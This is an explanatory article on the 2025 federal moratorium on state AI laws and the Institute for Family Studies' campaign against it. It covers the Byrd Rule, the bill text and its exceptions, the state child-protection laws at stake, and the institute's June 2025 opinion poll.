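# The Institute for Family Studies and the 2025 Federal Moratorium on State AI Laws

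## The moratorium and the institute that opposed it

On May 22, 2025, the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states and cities from enforcing most of their laws on artificial intelligence for ten years. The clause was headed "Moratorium" and became known by that name. The Senate removed it on July 1 by 99 votes to 1, and it never became law. One of the groups that campaigned against it was the Institute for Family Studies (IFS), a conservative-leaning research organization in Charlottesville, Virginia, that works on marriage and family life. IFS argued that the moratorium would void state laws protecting children.

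### Why the ban went into a budget bill

Lawyers call it preemption when federal law displaces state law. The moratorium would have preempted state AI laws without putting federal rules in their place. In *The House Reconciliation Bill's AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2025) called that unprecedented on such a scale. The nearest cases Weil could find were two much narrower laws, the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which stopped states from taxing internet access, and a 1978 law that ended state regulation of airline fares and routes.

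Supporters of the moratorium thought state regulation was the problem. About 1,000 AI bills had passed or were pending in states and localities, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision*. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told the paper that a moratorium would hold back a flood of contradictory mandates and help American companies compete with China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later praised the bill for creating "a single national standard for AI", in a post quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding* (2025). The bill suspended the states' rules but did not create a national standard to replace them.

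Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end a filibuster, and Republicans held 53 seats. A reconciliation bill avoids this threshold because the Senate limits debate on it and can pass it by simple majority. Congress created the procedure in 1974 and uses it mainly for permanent spending and revenue programs, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *The Budget Reconciliation Process* (2022). Weil thought the moratorium "almost certainly" lacked the votes to pass as ordinary legislation, and suggested that this was perhaps why it appeared in H.R. 1, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which mainly dealt with taxes and immigration.

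Reconciliation bills are subject to the Byrd Rule, named after the late Senator Robert Byrd, which keeps unrelated matter out of them. Each provision has to change federal spending or revenue, and the change must not be "merely incidental" to some other purpose. Any senator can object to a provision on the floor. The presiding officer then rules on the objection, and overturning the ruling takes 60 votes. In practice, the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, hears both parties beforehand, and the majority drops any provisions she advises against.

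House Republicans had paired the moratorium with spending in Section 43201, which opened with $500 million for the Commerce Department to modernize its own computer systems with commercial AI and set out the ban on state enforcement two subsections later. Weil did not expect the pairing to save the moratorium. A provision with no budget effect of its own can survive if it is a "necessary term or condition" of one that does have an effect, but the Commerce Department can buy software whether or not Colorado enforces its AI statute. Weil also pointed to 2021, when the parliamentarian advised against a minimum-wage increase even though the Congressional Budget Office had projected substantial effects on the budget.

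A better way to satisfy the Byrd Rule was to make the policy a condition of receiving federal money. Legislative Procedure's *What the Byrd Rule Actually Does* describes an earlier reconciliation bill in which the policy was the condition and the change in funding was the budgetary effect. Senate Republicans took this approach in June.

### The text and its versions

Section 43201(c) of the House-passed bill provides that, for ten years from enactment, no state or political subdivision may enforce any of its own laws or regulations "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems entered into interstate commerce". The section makes several exceptions, including one for provisions that carry a criminal penalty.

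The moratorium defined an AI system broadly, as any data system, hardware, tool or utility that runs even partly on AI. Its definition of an automated decision system could cover even an ordinary credit-scoring formula, because it included any process derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI that issues a score, classification or recommendation to "materially influence or replace human decision making".

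The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws but not from passing them, as Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, noted in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*. She thought states were unlikely to adopt laws they could not enforce.

The provision changed several times between May and late June:

- May 13: The House Energy and Commerce Committee approves a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws.
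- May 22: The full House passes the bill, 215 to 214, with the ban in the words above. It applies to every state, and no state can opt out.
- June 5: Republicans on the Senate Commerce Committee, under its chairman Ted Cruz of Texas, release their own version. They drop the flat ban and make a ten-year halt in enforcement a condition of federal broadband money. According to Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025), the text adds $500 million for AI infrastructure to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion grant program. The Commerce Department could also take back BEAD money it had already awarded to a state that did not comply, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Senate Budget Bill Attempts to Tie BEAD Funds to AI Regulation* (2025).
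- June 21: The parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, finds that the Senate version satisfies the Byrd Rule. The wording stays the same, but the moratorium can now pass with a simple majority, as Hendrix (2025) explained in *Proposed Federal Moratorium on State AI Laws Clears Hurdle in US Senate*.
- June 25: Cruz publishes a revised text. The moratorium becomes a "temporary pause", and Cruz's committee states that it binds only those states that choose to take a share of the new $500 million.
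- June 27: MacDonough, who has reopened her review, allows the provision only if its conditions apply to the new $500 million and to nothing else. Senate Democrats announce the decision, reported in Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025).

Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025) describes MacDonough's first ruling as a surprise, but notes that the moratorium's link to federal spending had made approval easier. Analysts at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, had expected the June 5 draft to fail because they read it as still close to a freestanding ban. They thought the June 25 text tied the moratorium more closely to BEAD funding.

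Cruz and Cantwell disagreed about how much of that funding was at stake. Cruz's office told Broadband Breakfast that the government had already committed all the older BEAD money and that the condition applied only to the new $500 million. Cantwell replied that the text held the full $42 billion "hostage". Shared equally among fifty states, the new fund comes to $10 million each and the whole program to roughly $850 million each. MacDonough's second ruling settled what the provision was allowed to do, but not whether the text as drafted complied. As late as June 30, Arnold and Bullock (2025) wrote in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* that a court would most likely read the latest text as covering all $42.45 billion. The moratorium's length stayed at ten years until the last days, when Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed to cut it to five. According to Inside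 Privacy, that deal collapsed before the vote.

### The Institute for Family Studies

IFS was founded in 2009 and was called the Ridge Foundation until 2013, according to *Institute for Family Studies (IFS)*, a profile in InfluenceWatch, an online directory of advocacy groups. The profile classes IFS as right-of-center. The institute's founder is Brad Wilcox, a sociologist at the University of Virginia. It has been very small for most of its history, with revenue of $316,288 in 2013 and $1,366,757 in 2023. Over roughly that period, the Lynde and Harry Bradley Foundation, a conservative funder, gave it between $50,000 and $150,000 a year. The Institute for Family Studies' *Annual Report 2025* lists total donations of $2,975,405 for 2025 and names twelve staff.

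The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, recommended $550,000 for an IFS project titled "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI". The funder's *Institute for Family Studies* (2026) lists the amount, and its *2025 Grants* page places the award in 2025 without giving a month, so the money may have come before or after the fight over the moratorium. If IFS received all of it that year, the grant made up nearly a fifth of its donations. That is a large share from one funder with a strong interest in AI regulation, but IFS had already been pressing for laws against technology companies for years.

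That work belongs to the Family First Technology Initiative, which Michael Toscano directs. IFS also has programs on marriage and birth rates. Toscano was executive director of the whole institute until 2025. A press release from that January lists him in the post, and the Federal Trade Commission's *Attention Economy Speaker Bios*, for a workshop that June, describe him as a former executive director. His colleague Jared Hayden, then a policy analyst, focuses on children's online safety, including social media, AI chatbots and AI in schools, according to IFS's *Jared Hayden* page.

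Toscano traces the program to a 2019 meeting in Richmond, Virginia, where several dozen mothers told him and Wilcox that the biggest threat to their families was their children's addiction to electronic devices. He gave this account after the Senate vote in *Putting Family First in Technology*, an interview with the institute's own press officer, Chris Bullivant.

The institute then drafted model state laws and briefed state legislators, first on age verification, which requires pornography sites to check that their visitors are adults. When the industry challenged the Texas version, Wilcox, the psychologists Jean Twenge and Jonathan Haidt, and other scholars filed a brief defending it. The Supreme Court upheld the law 6–3 in 2025. IFS also worked on app-store laws, which give parents a say over what their children download. Wilcox and Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, praised that state's law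 in a Wall Street Journal article.

It is hard to determine how many laws the Institute for Family Studies (IFS) can take credit for. On its *Family First Technology Initiative* page, the institute claims more than a dozen on children's online safety, while Toscano told Bullivant that IFS had "contributed" to several dozen. Both figures are the institute's own, and other groups worked on the same bills. The page also quotes outside observers, including the New York Times, which called the institute "a catalyst" for laws on online pornography and social media. These were state laws, so a ten-year bar on state enforcement threatened the way IFS worked, even if many of its existing laws had little to do with AI. IFS did not object to federal legislation as such, and Toscano wanted Congress to pass a national age-verification law with stronger enforcement.

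In January 2025, four months before the House vote, Toscano and four co-authors had set out a broader program, "A Future for the Family: A New Technology Agenda for the Right", in the religious journal First Things. It argued that military, bureaucratic and corporate purposes had shaped modern technology and that families should now become "a primary constituency" of it. Catholic News Agency's *Catholics back new pro-family agenda on technology and human flourishing* summarizes its ten principles. Some had nothing to do with software, such as respect for "the natural cycle of mortality" and support for natural fertility methods. Others were closer to the later dispute and called for protection from AI-generated sexual content, limits on addictive design in children's devices and stronger data protection.

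The statement also proposed that religious conservatives and the so-called tech right, who had both helped elect Donald Trump, form an alliance and govern together, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *A New Pro-Family Tech Agenda for the Right* (2025). The presidents of the Heritage Foundation and the Ethics and Public Policy Center signed the statement, as did scholars from the American Enterprise Institute. Brad Littlejohn, a co-author, later became chair of a coalition for AI safeguards that includes IFS and Heritage, which IFS announced in *Pro-family coalition launches to shield children from AI dangers* (2026).

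### The comparison with Section 230

Toscano told Bullivant that with the moratorium, "we were about to repeat the Section 230 fiasco". Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. A person defamed in a forum post can sue whoever wrote it, but generally not the forum. Toscano said that Congress had wanted to protect a young industry, and that federal judges then read the statute so broadly that companies escaped "practically any liability whatsoever". He blames this for the cyberbullying, pornography and child sexual abuse material on social media.

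The comparison with Section 230 is a good one for showing how Congress behaves. Section 230 has been in force for more than thirty years, and Congress has found it very hard to revise. Like Section 230, the moratorium would have protected an industry before anyone knew what harm its products might do. Section 230 also takes power from the states by overriding conflicting state laws, as the moratorium would have. The moratorium's loose phrase "otherwise regulating" would have left judges plenty of room for interpretation, which Toscano thinks is where Section 230 went wrong.

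The comparison to Section 230 is less accurate as a description of the law. Section 230 limits liability for other people's speech. When a chatbot gives a teenager dangerous advice, no other user wrote the words, and it is doubtful that Section 230 covers them. The moratorium would have limited what states could enforce, whether or not speech was involved, and Cantwell's examples include bans on rent-setting algorithms. Federal law would still have applied to AI companies, so Toscano's claim that the moratorium would shield them "from liability for harms they might commit" is too broad, though how much ordinary state law would have survived was disputed.

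Section 230 also has no end date and no state can decline it, whereas the moratorium would have run for ten years, and by late June Cruz was presenting it as a bargain states could refuse. Toscano acknowledged that the provision had "changed quite a bit over time", but held that Congress was still essentially moving to block all state regulation of AI for a decade. Apart from the exceptions, that is a fair account of what the House passed, but it fits the June 25 text only if Cantwell was right about the $42 billion.

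## Would the moratorium have voided state child-protection laws?

In *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin*, an article that IFS published on June 25, 2025, Toscano and his colleague Grant Bailey named the kinds of state law they expected the moratorium to block. They cited a Utah law that "bars mental health chatbots from soliciting users with advertisements", "several laws nationwide" that make companion chatbots disclose that they are not human, and "numerous laws, in blue and red states" against sexual deepfakes, including AI-made CSAM.

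The Institute for Family Studies was right that the moratorium would have voided the chatbot laws, though it misdescribed Utah's. It was mostly wrong that the House-passed bill would have voided laws against sexual deepfakes, because that bill exempted criminal laws. Its case was stronger against the Senate's June 5 draft, which dropped that exemption.

### The exceptions in each version

The House committee's May 13 version also covered criminal laws. Branch wrote in *Stop AI Preemption*, a briefing for the consumer group Public Citizen, that lawmakers exempted those laws after a backlash, to address concerns about deepfake pornography. In *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a committee spokesperson said that the committee had consulted consumer groups and that the change was important for enforcing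 the law on child sexual abuse material.

*H.R. 1*, which the U.S. House of Representatives passed on May 22, exempts any provision from its moratorium "to the extent that the violation of such provision carries a criminal penalty". The Senate Commerce Committee's draft of June 5 has no such exemption. *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025), by TCAI, an advocacy group that tracks AI bills, includes the full text of that draft.

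| Exception | House text, May 22 | Senate draft, June 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Laws whose main purpose and effect is to ease the deployment of AI | Yes | Yes |
| Requirements under a generally applicable law | Yes, if the law treats comparable non-AI systems the same way | Yes, "such as a body of common law" |
| Fees and bonds | Yes, if reasonable, cost-based and equal for comparable systems | Yes, on the same terms |
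| Provisions that carry a criminal penalty | Yes | No |

In a summary that covered both bills, Cantwell wrote that criminal laws against deepfakes would survive, but this was true only of the House text.

Supporters relied mainly on the exception for generally applicable laws. Axios' *State AI pause heads for Senate floor showdown* (2025) reported Cruz's position that laws not specific to technology, such as those on consumer protection and intellectual property, would be unaffected. The Senate Commerce Committee, which he chaired, repeated the assurance for the June 25 text in *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text*. But it is unclear exactly which laws count as generally applicable. Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, found that experts agreed on very little beyond the basic point that such a law does not single out AI. Courts would have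 had to rule on laws that fall between a fraud statute, which qualifies, and a statute on AI developers, which does not. One example is Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which bans voice cloning by any technology but exists because of AI.

In both texts, the word "and" joins the conditions about easing deployment, general applicability and fees. Under a literal reading, a law would have to meet all of them to be exempt, and a fraud statute would fail because its main purpose is not to promote AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) treats the exceptions as separate, which is surely what the drafters intended. A court could also hold that an ordinary fraud statute does not regulate AI and so needs no exception.

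### Utah's law on mental health chatbots

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025), or HB 452, took effect on May 7, 2025. It covers chatbots that hold conversations like those a person might have with a licensed therapist, if the company presents them as therapy or a reasonable person would take them for it. The law does not cover apps that only play scripted meditations. The chatbot must disclose that it is an AI before anyone uses it, when a user starts a conversation after a week away, and whenever a user asks. The company may not sell what users type.

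HB 452 allows a chatbot to promote a product in conversation if it clearly labels the advertisement and discloses any sponsorship. The company may not use a person's messages to choose the product or tailor the pitch. It also may not use them to decide whether to show an advertisement, unless the advertisement is for the chatbot itself. For example, the company may not show someone a mattress advertisement because they told the chatbot about their insomnia.

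So "bars" was the wrong word. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026), a later IFS memo, more accurately describes the rule as a duty to "clearly demarcate" advertisements, but it omits the ban on targeting, which probably protects users more than the labeling requirement does.

IFS was nonetheless right that the moratorium would have blocked the law, because none of the exceptions in the House text or the June 5 draft fits it. HB 452 regulates one kind of AI by name, so it is not generally applicable, and it imposes rules on data handling and disclosure. It carries no criminal penalty. The state can fine a company up to $2,500 for each violation, and a court can order the company to give up money it made unlawfully or impose a penalty of up to $5,000 for each breach of an order. The part most likely to survive is a defense that suppliers can use in certain professional-licensing cases if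 they file a safety policy with the state and follow it. Among other things, the policy must describe how the company involves licensed therapists and how it tests that the chatbot is no riskier than a licensed therapist.

HB 452 is a weaker example of a child-protection law because it protects any "individual located in the state" and has no separate rules for minors. Even without HB 452, the agency that enforces it could probably have used Utah's Consumer Sales Practices Act, a general statute it also enforces, against a chatbot company that deceived its customers. It would have had more trouble using a general statute to stop a company from mining therapy conversations for advertising.

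### Companion chatbots

IFS's reference to "several laws nationwide" on AI companions was premature. Davis Polk's *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws* (2025) describes New York's law as the first to require certain safeguards for AI companions. That law took effect on November 5, 2025, and California's followed in January 2026.

Utah already had a broader disclosure law. Its Artificial Intelligence Policy Act took effect on May 1, 2024, and legislators amended it in March 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check*. The act requires certain businesses to disclose that a customer is dealing with generative AI, and others to do so when the customer asks. Cantwell lists it among the laws that the moratorium would stop states from enforcing. The text supports her, because the duty applies only to generative AI.

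The House bill would also have prevented New York from enforcing its companion chatbot law from the day it took effect. The New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires a notice that the user is not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, by seeking civil penalties, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* (2025). IFS was therefore right about the law on companion chatbots, though it misstated how many statutes existed.

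Supporters could answer that older law covers the worst cases. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* lists unfair and deceptive practices law, civil rights law, product recalls and common-law remedies among the protections the moratorium would have left in place. A companion app that tells a teenager it is a real girl may well be deceptive under such laws. It is harder to apply them to an app that never mentions whether it is human, which is the case the disclosure laws address.

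### Sexual deepfakes and CSAM

Most state laws against sexual deepfakes are criminal. *Keeping States From Governing AI Helps Big Tech and Harms Kids* (Tutor, 2025), an article by a Heritage Foundation analyst, reports that 38 states had extended their CSAM laws to AI-generated material by late June 2025. The House bill would have left all the criminal provisions in force, so on that text IFS was wrong to include "child pornography" in what the moratorium would "sweep away".

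The House exemption does not cover civil provisions. If a statute both makes a deepfake a crime and lets the victim sue, the exemption protects only the criminal provision. Cantwell gives two examples of civil laws at risk. Washington State lets a person sue over the disclosure of a fabricated intimate image, though she allows that a court might consider that law neutral enough to survive. California requires social media platforms to give people a way to report sexual deepfakes of themselves, and to remove those that meet the law's criteria. One could argue from the text that private lawsuits would have survived anyway, since the moratorium restricts what a state may "enforce" and a victim is not the state. But the House text counts "civil liability" among the requirements that a law may not impose on AI, which suggests that the drafters meant to cover lawsuits too.

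The June 5 draft also put the criminal laws in doubt. A prosecutor would have had to argue that the state's CSAM law was generally applicable, or that it did not regulate AI. Both are good arguments where a state has added AI-made images to an existing child pornography statute, because such a law punishes a person for an image, whatever tool made it, and places no duty on the company that makes the image generator. A separate statute that made the use of AI part of the crime would have been easier to challenge. Courts would probably have tried to uphold these laws, but defendants would have had an argument that was unavailable under the House text.

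R Street held that CSAM laws were exempt all along. Blackburn still insisted on naming them in the June 29 compromise, so at least one senator was not satisfied with the earlier wording. IFS was right to see a risk in the Senate version, though "sweep away" was too strong even for that version. Tutor went further, writing that the 12 states without such a law could not enact one if they took the money. They could have enacted one but might have been unable to enforce it.

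Federal law would have filled part of the gap. Cruz sponsored the Take It Down Act, which Congress passed in 2025. According to Hayden, it makes publishing AI-made CSAM a federal crime and makes social media platforms liable for hosting nonconsensual sexual deepfakes. The moratorium applied only to state laws, so it would not have affected the act. State laws often go further by also punishing people who create the images.

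New York's SAFE for Kids Act, which Tutor mentions, would have been a better social media example for IFS. It requires a parent's consent before a platform shows a minor an addictive algorithmic feed. Such a feed consists of automated recommendations, so it plausibly counts as an "automated decision system", and a rule that applies only to these feeds is hard to call generally applicable. Tutor also thought age-verification laws were in danger, which is less convincing because a pornography site must check ages whether or not it uses AI to do so.

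### What a state could keep by refusing the money

The House bill bound every state. The June 5 draft appeared to do the same, because it forbade any "eligible entity" in the BEAD program from enforcing AI laws, and all states are eligible. The June 25 text, quoted by the Center for American Progress, narrowed the ban to states that had BEAD money "obligated" to them after the bill became law. Obligating money means legally committing it to a recipient, sometimes long before paying it out.

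A state that turned down the new money would therefore have kept its laws. Cruz's Senate Commerce Committee stressed this in a one-page summary, *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*, which calls the pause "voluntary and not a federal mandate on states". If Utah had declined its share, it could have kept enforcing HB 452, and the institute's claim would have been false there.

Critics thought refusing would be harder than that. In *The AI Moratorium*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock and Arnold (2025) pointed out that a state which accepted any of the new $500 million and then broke the moratorium, even by accident, could lose its entire earlier BEAD award. A state that accepted none of the new money could also become subject to the moratorium if the Commerce Department withdrew its earlier award for poor performance or wasteful spending and then committed that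 money again. They also thought companies could probably enforce the moratorium themselves. A chatbot maker facing a fine in Utah could have asked a court to block it, much as airlines have used the 1978 law on air fares to block state rules.

Cantwell used Utah as an example in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*. Commerce had obligated $317 million to the state, but Utah had not yet committed any of it to the companies that would build the networks. Cantwell argued that Utah could not do so without certifying that it complied with the moratorium, even if it wanted no money from the new fund. If Utah had kept its AI laws, it would have lost only its share of that fund on Cruz's reading, about $10 million if divided equally, but would have put $317 million at risk on Cantwell's. The Center for American Progress thought a June 27 rewrite had fixed nearly all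 of these problems, though one phrase could still be read to cover the older money.

Heritage Foundation writers Cochrane and Fitzhenry (2025) argued in *Senate’s Rebranded AI Moratorium Is Fatally Flawed* that the condition would bind the wrong states. Supporters had promoted the moratorium largely as a way to restrain California and New York, but both states could refuse the money and go on regulating AI, with effects on the whole country. California's BEAD award was $1.9 billion, about 0.6 percent of its annual budget of about $327 billion, and New York's was $664.6 million, about 0.3 percent of its budget of roughly $254 billion. Smaller conservative states with large rural populations could not afford to refuse the money.

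This argument is strong if the whole BEAD program was at stake, and much weaker if only the new fund was. Tutor's example of a state that could not refuse had a $4 billion budget. Giving up $10 million would take 0.25 percent of that state's annual budget, about the same burden as New York would bear by refusing its entire award. So if only the new fund was at stake, few states would have lost their child-protection laws against their will. But the moratorium would also have done little about California, so the Heritage writers' objection that it would miss its main target holds in both cases.

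### The patchwork and the race with China

Supporters had reason to worry about differing state laws, because a company that offers one AI model nationwide must either follow the strictest state's rules everywhere or maintain different versions for different states. The Senate Commerce Committee warned of "an unworkable patchwork of disparate and conflicting state AI laws" and objected to a single state setting the rules for the entire country. It quoted Vice President JD Vance's argument that restricting AI would favor established companies, which can better afford to comply. The committee thought states should use technology-neutral laws instead. It also warned that the United States would risk losing its AI lead to China unless Congress acted soon, and that the country leading in AI would shape the century. Some supporters added that Congress would eventually write national rules that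 made the state ones unnecessary.

The number of bills strengthened the argument. Just after the vote, Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* reported nearly 100 state AI laws, with almost 1,000 more on the way. Axios cited a count by the National Conference of State Legislatures of more than 75 new measures in 28 states and the Virgin Islands in the first half of 2025.

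In an April 2026 memo, Hayden replied that most bills fail and most that pass place no requirements on AI companies. Of 1,136 AI-related bills in 2025, states enacted 136, and only 26 of those directly regulated AI companies. Hayden also examined 276 AI-related laws that states enacted from 2023 through 2025. Only 33, in 12 states, placed specific duties on companies that develop or deploy AI. Another 43 were budget measures, some of which funded university courses or wildfire forecasting. The 276 laws also included 26 on child sexual abuse material and 10 on chatbots. Hayden saw a growing consensus in the laws as a whole.

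The count is good evidence against the claim that the industry faced a thousand conflicting laws. It is weaker evidence against the worry about California, since one demanding law in a large market can change a product everywhere. Supporters can also point to Colorado, where Governor Jared Polis asked legislators to rework the state's broad 2024 law on AI discrimination before it took effect and said he would prefer a federal framework. The memo includes laws enacted after the vote, such as California's on companion chatbots, so it cannot show exactly what the moratorium would have blocked in June 2025.

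The China argument is much stronger against some state laws than others. Rules on how companies build and test their most powerful models could conceivably slow American developers. It is hard to see how reminding users every three hours that an AI companion is not human, or labeling an advertisement in a therapy app, would do so. The committee's one-page summary does not distinguish between these two kinds of law. A narrower provision could have suspended the rules on developing models and left the chatbot laws in force.

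IFS has since said that it could accept some form of federal preemption. In a memo, Hayden calls preemption "a normal component of American life" and says it can be useful if Congress tailors it properly. Hayden cites as a model a later bill by Blackburn that would let states enact stronger protections for children and consumers than the federal ones.

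## The letters, articles and opinion poll of June 2025

In his interview with Bullivant, Toscano said that IFS "did what we usually do: public education". It explained its concerns to lawmakers, signed several letters, published articles and, "most importantly", did original research, by which he meant an opinion poll. The interview probably took place soon after the Senate vote, since Bullivant calls the Supreme Court's June ruling on age verification "recent".

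Toscano made fairly modest claims for IFS, even though he was speaking to a colleague after a victory. He called the institute "a small part" of a movement of parents, religious leaders and state officials. He credited the senators who led the opposition and three Heritage Foundation analysts, whose work on the bill he described as "critical to our success".

### The coalition letters

IFS signed at least two letters to congressional leaders in the week before the vote. Four groups led the first, dated June 27: Encode AI, which campaigns on AI safety; Common Sense Media, which rates films and apps for parents; Fairplay, which opposes marketing to children; and the Young People's Alliance. Encode AI (2025) announced the letter the next day with more than 140 signatories and reported that Senator Blackburn had shared it. The second letter, dated June 30, opposed the five-year compromise. The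 same groups led it, except that Americans for Responsible Innovation replaced Fairplay. The Future of Life Institute, which recommended its grant to IFS the same year, also signed.

IFS did not lead either letter, or the earlier one of May 21, in which 77 organizations, including the same four groups, opposed the House text. The announcement by Common Sense Media (2025) does not list the other signatories.

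Groups that agree on little else signed the June 27 letter, including the NAACP, the teachers' union AFT, Public Citizen, and two conservative Christian groups, the Center for Arizona Policy and the Minnesota Family Council. Many of the other signatories work against sex trafficking or represent parents whose children were harmed online. The letter was mostly about their shared concern, the harm AI products do to children. The signatories warned of sexualized AI companions, deepfake pornography and feeds that show teenagers videos about eating disorders. They also wanted states to remain free to act while Congress did not, a position that did not require them to agree on what an AI law should contain.

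Other coalitions wrote without IFS. Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), a June 25 letter from well over a hundred organizations, gave much more space to discrimination in hiring, housing and health care. Common Sense Media, Encode AI, the AFT and Public Citizen signed it too, but no conservative family group did. IFS was also absent from a June 23 letter by Logos & Sofia (2025), a coalition of faith leaders that included the president of the National Association of Evangelicals. That absence is more surprising, because the coalition's priorities included protecting children from "predatory digital environments" and people from AI-made sexual images. Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate* (2025) does not list IFS among the backers of a petition with over 60,000 signatures.

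IFS joined the letter campaign late, as one name among many, but later took a more prominent part. When the White House was preparing an executive order against state AI laws, IFS published a letter, *Mr. President, It's Time to Put Kids First in AI Policy*, asking the president not to sign the order. IFS's name comes first, ahead of an alphabetical list that includes Common Sense Media.

### The appeal to Republicans

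The institute aimed its articles at Republicans, who controlled both chambers. Toscano and Hayden published the first, *Republicans Must Say No to the AI Regulation Moratorium* (2025), in Newsweek on June 17. They wrote that voters angry about smartphones and social media, and anxious about losing their jobs to automation, had helped return Trump to the White House. In their view, his administration had initially seemed likely to put people first in its technology policy, but in its effort to beat China, the party had gone back to its "old libertarian habits of deferring to Big Tech's interests".

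The two men argued, without asking Republicans to choose between AI and families, that good results depend on deliberate policy and that technological progress "should never come at the expense of the family or the human person". The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, quoted the passage.

Their second article appeared in the political magazine Compact in late June, after the parliamentarian cleared the moratorium. By then they thought it had "a very good chance of becoming law". They called the wish to stay ahead of China "understandable" and acknowledged that supporters wanted to protect the industry from regulators in California, Colorado and New York, but answered that the Republican senators who opposed the moratorium did not believe national security required them to sacrifice families to corporate power. They also repeated the Heritage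 Foundation's argument that the broadband condition would bind the wrong states.

Toscano and Hayden gave a moral answer to the practical argument that state rules would slow American companies down. A supporter of the moratorium could agree that families matter and still accept that argument. Toscano and Hayden mentioned Utah's law on therapy chatbots only as something the senators had a moral duty to protect, and did not consider whether such a law would slow companies down.

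In Compact, Toscano and Hayden also tried to explain why young voters disliked the moratorium so much. They cited Federal Reserve research showing that, the pandemic aside, unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 27 was at its highest in more than a decade. They added that AI was already reducing entry-level office jobs, and that people who had grown up with social media knew what early deregulation could do. These are plausible guesses, but the institute did not ask poll respondents for their reasons. The jobs explanation also fits poorly with the state laws IFS was defending, such as bans on sexual deepfakes, which do not help graduates find work.

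### The poll

YouGov, a polling company, ran the survey for IFS on June 18, 2025. It asked 763 people who had voted in the 2024 presidential election whether they "support or oppose Congressional legislation that would block states from regulating A.I.", with the block lasting "for ten years". Toscano and Bailey reported for IFS on June 25 that 36 percent were strongly opposed, 19 percent somewhat opposed, 11 percent somewhat in favor and 7 percent strongly in favor, while 27 percent were not sure.

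That makes 55 percent against and 18 percent for, or about 3 to 1. The table uses further figures from an Institute for Family Studies press release. The "not sure" figures for young voters and the income groups are 100 minus the other answers.

| Group | Oppose | Support | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2024 voters | 55% | 18% | 27% |
| Trump voters | 44% | 23% | 33% |
| Harris voters | 65% | 14% | 20% |
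| Ages 18–34 | 70% | 10% | about 20% |
| Family income under $50,000 | 49% | 18–20% | 31–33% |
| $50,000 to under $120,000 | 56% | 18–20% | 24–26% |
| $120,000 or more | 67% | 18–20% | 13–15% |

Opponents outnumbered supporters in every group, but they were only a plurality among Trump voters (44 percent) and voters aged 65 and over (45 percent). Toscano and Bailey correctly wrote in June that more Trump voters opposed the moratorium than supported it. IFS was less careful in November, when it polled voters again, this time about a plan to put preemption into a military spending bill. The summary at the top of its *Poll* claims "majorities across parties", although only 43 percent of Trump voters were opposed.

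Opposition to the moratorium rose with voters' income, while support hardly changed. The share of voters with no opinion therefore fell as income rose.

Toscano later told Bullivant that "nobody liked this thing" except a few policy experts in Washington and powerful people in Silicon Valley, but his own poll found that nearly one in five voters, and nearly one in four Trump voters, supported it.

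### How precise the figures are

A poll can miss the true figure by chance because it reaches only some of the people it describes. For a simple random sample and a result near 50 percent, the usual margin of error is 0.98 divided by the square root of the number of people questioned. For 763 people, the margin is 3.5 percentage points either way. If pollsters drew many such samples, about 95 in 100 would give a result within that distance of the true figure.

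The real margin of error is somewhat larger because YouGov weights its answers, counting some people more than others so that the sample resembles the population. In YouGov's *Policy Support* (2025), an August survey of 1,073 people, the margin was 3.9 points after weighting, while the simple formula gives 3.0. If weighting had a similar effect in the IFS poll, its margin was about 4.6 points. The true share of voters opposed could then have been as low as 50.4 percent, so the claim of a majority only just holds. The 37-point lead of opponents over supporters is far too large to be explained by sampling error.

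The figure for young voters is much less certain. If people aged 18 to 34 made up a fifth of the sample, there were about 150 of them, and the margin of error for that group was 8 points before weighting and about 10 after. A ratio such as 7 to 1 is especially unstable because the smaller number is so small. If support among young voters had been 15 percent instead of 10, with opposition unchanged, the ratio would have been below 5 to 1.

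The November poll gives good reason to doubt the most striking figure from June, the 7 to 1 opposition to preemption among voters under 35. In November, that group opposed it by 61 to 22 percent, which is less than 3 to 1, while voters as a whole opposed it by 57 to 19 percent, almost the same as in June. The question had changed between the polls, so the difference among younger voters may or may not reflect a change in opinion. IFS had cited the 7 to 1 figure in Compact, and Toscano repeated it to Bullivant.

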